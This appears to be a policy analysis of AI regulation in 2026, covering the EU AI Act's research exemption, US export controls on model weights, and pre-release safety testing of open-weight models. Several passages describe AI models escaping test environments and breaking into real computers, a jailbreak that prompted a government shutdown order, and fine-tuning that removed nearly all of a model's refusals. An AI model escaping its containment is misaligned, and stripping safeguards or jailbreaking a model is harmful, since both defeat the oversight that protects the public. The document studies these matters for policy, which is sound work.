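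The Act may treat a model as being on the market when a company puts it into its own product or service, even if the company does not sell the model separately. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes that does not cover models with systemic risk. A laboratory whose staff rely on an unreleased model with systemic risk for their daily work might therefore have duties for it. The Commission would have a weaker argument for applying those duties to a model that was only being tested.

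The limit on real-world testing does not clearly apply either. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental break-in does not fit that definition well, even though the models reached real computers. Laws on computer crime and data protection still apply, though criminal law usually requires intent.

On the wording alone, the lawyers seem to have the better argument about a model that its developer never releases, while the Commission seems to have the better argument about one already on sale. The hardest case is a model that escapes during a test and goes on sale a few months later. The Commission could then demand a risk assessment that takes account of the escape, but it is much less clear that it could fine the company for testing the model carelessly.

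### The Commission's inquiries

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on models. By August 26 it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The office's questions include whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

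*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on December 6, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far sent only information requests and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings might open in December or January and could end in fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organizations based in the EU.

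A separate problem is that the Act may not require laboratories to report some security incidents. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider that incident reportable under the Act but warn that future ones may not be. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later security incident known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The Act requires reports only of "serious" incidents, which include deaths, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. A break-in that the victim quickly contains may not qualify, even if it shows that a laboratory cannot control its models.

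### Research that nobody publishes

Article 2(8) sounds like protection for universities, but it can protect the most secretive work of the largest companies. The exemption depends on whether a model has reached the market, which a closed laboratory can delay indefinitely. A university that posts a modest model may lose the exemption the same day.

American export rules take nearly the opposite approach, excluding fundamental research only if the researchers intend to publish it. That would be a poor test for AI safety if it pushed developers to publish dangerous weights, but it shows that a law can protect open science without exempting every secret project.

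The EU could keep Article 2(8) for ordinary research and require developers to isolate and report on tests of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, whether or not they plan a release. Some American laws instead apply to the largest developers. Either approach would exempt almost all academic work. The main danger is that, if every test brought legal risk, companies might run fewer of the tests that show whether a model can hack. Requiring companies to contain tests and report escapes would be less likely to discourage testing than fining them for whatever the tests revealed.

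## United States export controls on closed model weights

American export law exempts published work, so the Commerce Department's first attempt to control model weights applied only to closed weights. The department issued the rule in January 2025 and dropped it in May, before any company had to comply. In June 2026 it used export law again, this time against two named models, and their developer, Anthropic, switched both off worldwide.

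### What the 2025 rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or diffusion rule, controlled advanced chips as well as weights. Its controls on weights would have been the first, according to the law firm Steptoe. A developer needed a license to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more. SB 1047 used the same compute threshold but also set a minimum cost. Officials would refuse a license by default unless the weights were going to one of 18 allied countries and territories, such as Germany, Japan or Taiwan. Companies based in those places or in the United States could receive weights without a license if they met security requirements, even at most of their sites in other countries. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

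The count of operations included fine-tuning and, in some cases, another model's training. If more than a tenth of a small model's training used text generated by one large closed model, the developer had to add the operations used to train the large model, unless the developer published the text. A small model distilled this way from a covered model was therefore covered too.

Take the company from the earlier examples, whose model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Under the diffusion rule, its duties depended on what it did with the weights:

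| What the company does | What the rule required |
|---|---|
| Sells a Brazilian firm access to the model over the internet | No license |
| Gives a German company a copy, with the required security | No license, under an exception |
| Gives a Brazilian company a copy | A license, which officials would presume to refuse |
| Posts the weights for anyone to download | No license |

The bureau chose to control weights because a foreign government can often work out a model's architecture but needs thousands of advanced chips to train its own weights. Officials would refuse license applications by default because a single leak would be hard to contain. The bureau did not control smaller models because foreign companies already had comparable ones.

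The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted open weights because it knew of no open-weight model above 10²⁶ operations and thought the best ones were weaker than the best closed models. It also decided that "for now" the benefits to small research groups and businesses outweighed the risks, and it promised to keep watching. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that the bureau did not believe any existing model met the criteria for control. Grok-3, the first model above the threshold by Epoch AI's estimate, came out a month after the rule.

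### How an open release could free closed models

The diffusion rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model. The bureau reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a weaker model when they could download a stronger one. To set the cutoff, officials would identify the most capable open-weight model on widely used benchmarks, then estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with fewer operations than that needed no license.

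If the estimate were 4 × 10²⁶ operations, this control would not restrict exports of the company's model, which took 1.2 × 10²⁶. Developers could also train the open model further and keep the new weights private. The resulting model stayed exempt unless the additional training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the estimate, whichever was higher. In this example the limit would be 10²⁶ operations, as much as the rule normally allowed for training an entire closed model.

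The cutoff was meant only to rise, because the estimate was not supposed to fall when training methods improved. A Chinese company could therefore have loosened American controls on American models by publishing a strong model. That makes sense if the only worry is theft, but it would have left the bureau with little control over the threshold.

The test also compared operations, although the concern was capability. If a closed laboratory had secret methods twice as efficient as the published ones, it could use 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that would take anyone else 6 × 10²⁶. That model would be well ahead of the best open one but still exempt. The bureau knew that closed developers had such methods, because it cited them as one reason closed models were stronger.

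### Why the rule never took effect

The Trump administration abandoned the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The Commerce Department told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

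None of these complaints was specifically about weights. The country tiers mattered mostly for chips, which many countries wanted to buy. The newsletter From the New World argued that the export limits would leave room for China to become the default partner of poorer countries, but praised the exemption for open models. The part of the rule on closed weights disappeared with little debate over whether it was a good idea.

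### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5, its most powerful public model, on June 9, 2026. On June 12 it received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the company's statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), the department ordered it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

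In *BIS's legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access*, Bullock (2026) identifies the document as an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license for a particular export. BIS did not need a general rule or compute threshold to issue it. The letter also went further than the 2025 diffusion rule, which put no new restrictions on selling access over the internet and let American and allied companies share controlled weights with their foreign staff.

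Treating access to a model as an export blurs the difference between having its weights and receiving its answers. These are fundamentally different problems, according to the legal and policy site Just Security. But a customer who gets around the safeguards may still receive dangerous answers, which was apparently the government's concern.

The letter gave no details. According to the consultancy FGS Global, officials cited a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) in Fable 5. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) adds that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused because he did not think a "narrow potential jailbreak" justified removing them for everyone.

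Anthropic called the order disproportionate. It said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the same capability, and warned that the precedent could "halt all new model deployments", since any new model may turn out to have a jailbreak. The comparison with other models is an argument about marginal risk, similar to Karn's complaint that his code was already available abroad. It would be convincing if those models were as capable and as easy to jailbreak, but outsiders could not check this because the government had given no details of its concern. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in opposing the order. But it did not object to the power itself. Earlier that month, Amodei had proposed that governments be able to block risky releases after mandatory testing by third parties.

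Three days after the shutdown, about 100 cybersecurity leaders called on the government to reverse the order. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* names Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and Katie Moussouris of Luta Security among them. They wrote that the order "has taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. How much defenders lost depends on how much better Fable 5 was than the models they could still use. If Anthropic was right that other models had the same capability, the order harmed defenders less but also had less benefit.

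Others objected to how the government had acted. The legal technology firm Legion LegalTech sued because its developers in Canada had lost access, and four House members from both parties asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the order's legal basis. Alan Rozenshtein, who had earlier denied a general right to distribute weights, argued that the government had great power over frontier models but no coherent legal framework for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The order worked much like withdrawing a license under Altman's 2023 plan, but without that plan's agency, published standards or capability threshold.

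The White House at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible. On June 26 the Commerce Department let roughly 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak and begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. Lutnick warned that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if the company did not keep its commitments.

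Officials soon got a similar result without an export order. Lau and colleagues report that in late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted organizations, and that the company agreed. The government later wrote a framework for such decisions but had not published it by October. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

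### Whether the exclusion rewards publication

Gomes calls the exemption for published weights "the open-weight paradox". Under the diffusion rule, a company could not give its model's weights to one Brazilian customer without a license, but it could publish them for anyone in the world without one.

An export control can do little about weights that are already public. The June order took effect the same day because a single company ran both models. If Anthropic had posted the weights of Fable 5 on June 11, it could still have closed its own service a day later, but foreigners would have kept their copies and the government would have had no one it could order to withdraw them.

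Before a model is published, the government could forbid its American developer to upload it, subject to the First Amendment. Export law excludes published information from control, but it already makes exceptions for encryption and for files that produce firearms. In 2025 the bureau based its decision on the open-weight models of the time, partly because they were weaker than closed ones. It did not claim that it lacked the power to control open weights. AISI estimates that the gap in hacking skill has since narrowed, so an official applying the same reasoning today might reach a different answer.

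The rule gave most closed developers little reason to publish their weights. It didn't restrict access over the internet, so a company selling such access didn't need a license and would have given away its product by publishing. The incentive was greater for a company whose foreign customers insist on running models on their own servers. A bank in Brazil, for example, could have downloaded an open-weight model immediately, but a company trying to sell the bank a closed model would probably have been refused a license.

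The June order may have done more for open weights than the exclusion did, because it showed customers how quickly they could lose a closed model and gave foreign buyers a good reason to want a model that no government could turn off. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.2 the next day and cited the order as evidence that nobody could rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%, The Next Web reports. Japan's Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and even Palantir, an American defense contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models, according to Lawfare. These are mostly sales pitches, and they don't show how many customers switched.

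Extending export controls to open weights would formally remove the paradox. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* opposes the extension. The extended controls would not bind Chinese developers, and limiting the use of their models inside the United States would require a different kind of rule.

### Chokepoints and chips

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". According to Just Security, Khawam is a former State Department lawyer who advised on export controls.

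A chokepoint is a step that only a few parties control, so downloading is not one. Uploading by an American developer is one, but only until the file is public. Training is a better candidate because it needs many chips, regardless of who does it or how they plan to use the weights. Access to closed models is another candidate, since a foreign developer may want to distill them into its own open-weight model. However, the June order shows how much restricting access can harm everyone else when the company can't tell its users apart.

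The main objection to Khawam's approach is that chokepoints may not last. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that export controls can gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. The two positions are compatible if the aim is only to reduce risk, because a delay can help defenders without determining who leads. But the delay helps only if someone uses it, and export controls do not ensure that.

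Chips are the chokepoint the government has relied on longest. It has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the diffusion rule would have extended the license requirement worldwide. As Gomes argued, export controls suit physical goods better than files. Chip controls also don't restrict papers, code or weights. They can make a Chinese open-weight model harder to train, even though no American rule can stop its release.

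A company can get around such a control by using chips in another country. The Commerce Department tried to close this gap on November 16, 2026, with a rule on overseas data centers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule further restricts supplies to data centers in countries under American arms embargoes, including China. The rule is meant to keep companies based in those countries from training advanced models on American chips. Data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers. Sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also require new licenses, because Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will pass chips on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licenses.

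The strongest reason to doubt chip controls is that after four years of them, the best open-weight model is Chinese and only about three months behind the best public closed models. Supporters can reply that the gap might have vanished without the controls, and that chips have reached China despite them. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between the chipmaker Nvidia and a Chinese company, Megaspeed, after which some chips may have ended up in China. The November rule could widen the gap if such leaks explain why it is small, but it will do much less if Chinese developers have caught up through better methods, distillation or their own chips.

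The new rule also creates diplomatic problems. In 2025 the administration rejected the diffusion rule partly because it offended dozens of countries. The new rule singles out only five countries that are not under any embargo, but it can still affect people who have nothing to do with China or closed models. For example, a university in Brazil may now have to wait for its supplier to get a license for advanced American chips, even if the university plans to publish everything it makes with them.

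## Testing open-weight models before release

American export rules do not cover published weights, and the EU applies the same testing duties to open and closed models above its threshold. Whether open weights need separate rules depends on how much danger a release adds and whether tests can measure that danger beforehand. Researchers, a US agency and several developers have been trying to answer both questions since 2024.

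### What a release adds

An open-weight model may give an accurate answer to a question about a dangerous virus, but so may a web search. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore ask about marginal risk, the extra danger of deliberate misuse that open models bring beyond closed models and older technology. They think anyone assessing this risk should work out six things:

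- who would misuse the model, and how;
- how much of this harm happens already;
- what defenses exist;
- what evidence shows that open models make the harm worse;
- how easily society could add new defenses;
- what the analysis assumes, and how uncertain it is.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They concluded that these studies were not enough to show an added risk, not that open models were safe.

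Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves, with opposite results. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for finding software flaws. Hackers had used automatic tools for this for years, defenders could use them too, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in doing it with open models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier to produce than Photoshop had, and people had already used them to harm victims. But many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop, so it was too late to stop their spread. Kapoor and colleagues recommended acting against versions built to make such images and against the images themselves, which is closer to a rule on uses than to a rule on weights.

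The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used the same idea in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report that President Joe Biden had ordered. The report counts a risk from open-weight models as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from closed-weight models, the risk from other technology, and the risk from open models that people can already download.

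NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence, set warning thresholds and be ready to act, if necessary by restricting access to models.

The plan's weakness is that proof of danger may arrive only after somebody has released the dangerous model, as NTIA warned. NTIA proposed watching the leading closed models, since open ones would probably match them within months or years. The resulting forecast is useful only if officials can act on it before the open models catch up.

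### What later models changed

The NTIA (2024) fact sheet limits its advice against restrictions to "currently available systems", and those systems are now long out of date. Kapoor and colleagues' low rating for hacking also depended on their stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense.

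Both assumptions are less safe in 2026. The AI security company Irregular tested Kimi K3, the open-weight model Moonshot released before K3.1 Pro. Irregular reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model forged certificates, exploited browsers and took over several machines in one attack. It was especially good at turning partial access into a complete attack. Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, but AISI warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

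Developers had also become less confident that their models posed little biological risk. By July 2025, OpenAI was, as a precaution, treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education make biological weapons. By NTIA's reasoning, these results were early evidence of the risks that future open-weight models could pose.

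Marginal risk is still the right question, but an assessment from 2024 is weak evidence about a model released today. Someone has to repeat the assessment before each important release, as OpenAI did in 2025.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous somebody could make the larger model. Other developers had mostly reported how often their finished models refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues point out that this tests the wrong thing, since attackers can change a model once they have it.

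OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions that the company wanted to answer before release. The first, about absolute risk, was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. OpenAI considers a model's biology capability High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second question, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

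Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They played this attacker themselves, using OpenAI's best training methods, and removed nearly all of the model's refusals without harming its other abilities. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking, neither of which OpenAI released.

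For comparison they used o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The biology version did as follows:

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
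| Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures that experts wrote out for the test | Worse | Clearly better |

The model beat the approximate expert score on the written questions but not on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four more tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. These comparisons probably exaggerate its lead over the other open models, because Wallace and colleagues did not also fine-tune those models for biology.

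The hacking tests were puzzles from security competitions and five simulated computer networks. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3, and none of the models, including o3, got through a simulated network without hints. Extra training in hacking made little difference, because most failures came from problems unrelated to security: poor time management, misuse of tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. These results were reassuring about gpt-oss but less so about its successors, since a model that gets better at long tasks in general may also get better at hacking without special training.

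OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either area, even after this fine-tuning. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near its level. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They thought the release might add slightly to the biological risk but would not significantly advance the frontier.

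METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's testing method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those. The sixth was to set out clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance but didn't reveal them. Outsiders can therefore learn a lot about how OpenAI tested the model, but not what result would have stopped the release.

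METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its text. METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. It also notes that the study left out the case where a biology start-up with more money than the imagined attacker greatly improves the model for honest reasons and publishes the result.

Even so, the study shows that a developer can run a demanding test before release without a law requiring it. It also shows that a rule for open weights would have to add a test of what the model can do after someone has stripped out every safeguard that can be removed.

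### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

If people can undo a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. By the usual formula, each model took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, less than a quarter of the compute at which the EU normally counts a model as general-purpose.

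The researchers filtered the training data to remove biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. One filter dropped every document with at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the total. A more selective version passed some of these documents to a small AI classifier, which decided which ones to keep. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on the dangerous topics and equally well on unrelated ones. They still performed poorly on the dangerous topics after O'Brien and colleagues trained them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about those topics. Safeguards added after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Some of these safeguards also failed when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on harmless text, but the effects of filtering lasted.

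The limits are important:

- The models were small and not competitive with other models of their size, and the tests consisted of multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge.
- A filtered model could still use dangerous information that somebody gave it, for example through a search tool.
- No defense withstood every combination of attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried.
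- Ten thousand steps is not a lot of training for a determined attacker, as they admit. They think good training data may be harder to get, since the dataset they used, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering also seems to work only for some abilities. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data without making their models reliably harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to help with harmful requests.

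The filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI cut several of the biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model without that cut. A model can apparently learn much the same from half the documents, at least when they cover the same material as the half that was removed.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit a different danger, hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) describes the model as being in the 3-trillion-parameter class, roughly 400 times the size of O'Brien and colleagues' models. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from both the training text and the exercises in which the model learns by trial and error. The company wanted to weaken the model's ability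 to find and exploit software flaws while keeping its general programming skills.

On Moonshot's own test of this ability, the filtered model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for an unfiltered version. The previous model had scored only 33%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Filtering therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. It also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, which might matter to an attacker who needs every step of a long attack to succeed. But K3.1 Pro is still a far better hacking tool than its predecessor.

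A likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general skills. A fact about a virus may appear in only a few documents, but a model that can read a large program, find a mistake and test a repair has already learned much of what it needs to exploit that mistake. Moonshot could not remove these skills without ruining the model for programmers. OpenAI's hacking tests support this explanation, since gpt-oss failed mostly because it lacked general skills.

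Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, suggests another possible reason. Moonshot made the new model by training Kimi K3 further, so filtering the new training data would not have removed what Kimi K3 had already learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training. Moonshot's figures don't show how much each explanation contributes.

Maier also notes that the announcement was a launch post rather than a technical report, and that outsiders could not check the scores before the company published the weights. The scores don't show how good the model might become at hacking if someone trained it on the filtered-out material. Wallace and colleagues asked that question about gpt-oss, and a regulator that accepted filtering as a safeguard would need to ask it too.

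Moonshot deserves some credit for measuring the effect and publishing a result that was only moderately favorable. But filtering that works well for biological facts may be much less effective for hacking, so a law should require developers to show that their safeguards work, not prescribe a particular one.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

Tse and colleagues published a voluntary risk framework for near-frontier open-weight models in November 2026. They mainly propose that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. An open release reaches everyone at once, including well-funded groups that can remove the safeguards and publish the result for people who lack the skill to remove them. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do, rather than by how it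 behaves on the day of release.

They then weigh this danger against society's ability to cope with it. The same model might be acceptable where companies that make DNA check their orders and hospitals repair their software quickly, but unacceptable where they don't. The assessment puts each model into one of three zones:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green: the risk is broadly acceptable, even after malicious changes | Release the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
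| Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with further safeguards | Release in stages, or give access only to approved users |
| Red: the risk is unacceptable | Suspend the release |

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Approved security partners tested the model first, and a wider group got access before Z.ai published the weights. Staging a release this way gives defenders a head start. But every stage before the last works like access to a closed model, and the protection it offers ends when the weights are published.

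Tse and colleagues leave loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, off their list of risks that open release makes worse. They see "no substantial evidence" that open release increases this risk compared with closed release, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. This argument is about marginal risk and doesn't imply that an open-weight model can't escape control. Their red zone still refers to limits on loss of control in an earlier framework.

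The argument is reasonable as a summary of the evidence, and the break-ins of July 2026 involved models that closed laboratories were testing. Still, open release could plausibly make things worse. If a closed model starts to behave dangerously, its developer can switch off every copy it runs, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 after the government's order. Nobody could do that with a model on thousands of private computers. But outside researchers can look for such behavior more easily if they have the weights. With so little evidence on either side, it seems premature to treat the two effects as equal.

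The bigger practical problem is that the zones have no numerical boundaries. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment", much as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and Z.ai helped write the framework it would use to judge its own models. Özcan and colleagues had written a year earlier that, with such discretion, one company may consider a model too dangerous to release while another publishes a similar one after hardly any testing. They want developers to demonstrate safety before each further degree of openness, which requires someone other than the developer to decide what counts as a demonstration.

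### What outsiders can do with the weights

A rule that delays or prevents releases also denies outsiders the chance to examine the models. Irregular tested Kimi K3 on its own copy, so Moonshot could not watch the tests, change the model halfway through or withdraw access if it disliked the results. With gpt-oss, by contrast, OpenAI decided what METR saw before the release and what METR could publish.

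Some research requires access to a model's weights. Scientists who study how a model reaches an answer have to examine the calculations inside it, which a service that returns only text doesn't show. Others need a model that stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on them. A closed model's safety filters can also interfere with research, such as simulations of online behavior that include people insulting each other.

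*Deep Ignorance* is an example of this kind of research. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study how the missing knowledge affects the models. Researchers need open models to test and improve safeguards for them, though small ones are often enough.

Bengio and colleagues also see these benefits in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Open weights let civil society, regulators and academics, as well as the developer's own staff, look for serious flaws, and let researchers build on models they could not afford to train. According to Tse and colleagues, the report says that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. Whether they do depends on the model. Helping a hundred laboratories would justify releasing a model that gives attackers no new options, but not one they could use to shut down hospitals.

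Researchers can't trace where a model's prejudices come from using the weights alone. They also need the training data, which most developers keep secret. And if an audit finds a problem after release, the developer can't recall the weights.

Developers could keep some of the benefits of open weights by giving the full weights to approved researchers before the public gets them. This would work quite well for auditing a dangerous model, because a flaw found at that stage can still stop the release. It works less well for independent science, since the developer chooses the researchers and may prefer friendly ones. A public body could choose them instead, but a student in a poor country would probably still have a better chance of getting access if anyone could download the model.

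### When small increases add up

Comparing each release with what people can already get lets risk build up, because every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 20% on a test of hacking skill, and experts agree that a model above 60% would be too dangerous to publish. A regulator allows any release that scores no more than 5 points above the best open model. The first developer publishes a model that scores 25%, the next publishes one that scores 30%, and so on. After eight releases the best open model scores 60%, and under this rule the regulator has to approve a ninth that scores 65%.

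Wallace and colleagues saw this danger in their own method and warned that a series of releases could reach high risk without any clear jump. Comparison with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 helped make gpt-oss look acceptable, and comparison with gpt-oss could do the same for the next model. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn about small increases. NTIA also wrote that it is not wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist, although its third comparison uses the moving baseline.

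Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It scored 48 points higher than its predecessor on Moonshot's test, but 9.5 points lower than its own unfiltered version. Moonshot preferred a third comparison, saying it did not want to release weights that would extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability. If that frontier includes closed models, almost any model that trails them passes, however dangerous, and the permitted level rises whenever a closed laboratory improves its model. Closed models are also a poor baseline for misuse, because their providers can watch for attackers and cut them off.

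A fixed limit avoids the problem, since the regulator in the example would refuse any model above 60%. The best objection is that refusing a model achieves little once somebody else has published one that scores 65%. For a single developer, this argument is strong but incomplete, because a second model may be cheaper to run or easier to adapt. Wallace and colleagues admit that test scores don't capture such differences.

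A lawmaker, by contrast, should compare the world with the law to the world without it, because a law applies to many releases. The difference may be the whole series of releases rather than the last 5 points, though only for developers the law can reach.

Small steps do let defenders adapt between them. Eight increases of 5 points over four years may do less harm than a single jump of 40 points, if hospitals and software companies use the time to fix their systems. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the level at which release is acceptable. The review would be more convincing if it used a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, and if someone checked whether defenses had improved.

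The case for a separate rule on weights is therefore strongest for a small group of models near the frontier. Before publishing one, a developer would test the most dangerous version that a capable attacker could make from it and compare the result with a fixed limit. Marginal risk would still help in deciding whether banning a particular release would achieve anything. O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models would not need the pre-release test, because they were weaker than open models of the same size already available to download.

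## The 2026 fight over Chinese open-weight models

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. Within days American officials threatened sanctions, and within two weeks most large American technology companies signed a letter defending open weights. People on both sides often said "open models" when they meant Chinese models, copied models or dangerous ones, and a rule on each of these would affect different people.

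### From Kimi K3 to the letters

Kimi K3 ranked third on one general index of AI models, second on another and first on a test of web programming, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). Moonshot acknowledged that the model "still trails the most powerful proprietary models". The company sold access to the model before publishing its weights on July 27.

By then the US government had reacted. On July 21 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that there were no detailed safety standards for American models yet. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, then accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distill American models, that is, to train its own model on their outputs. Bessent added that possible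 responses included sanctions and a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations that Americans may not supply without a license.

Start-ups sent their own letter, and on July 24 Nvidia and Microsoft led a larger one, which Meta and Palantir also signed. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although both sell mostly closed models and Axios had just described OpenAI as Anthropic's ally in warning about open weights. Well over 200 organizations eventually signed, including Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why on July 27.

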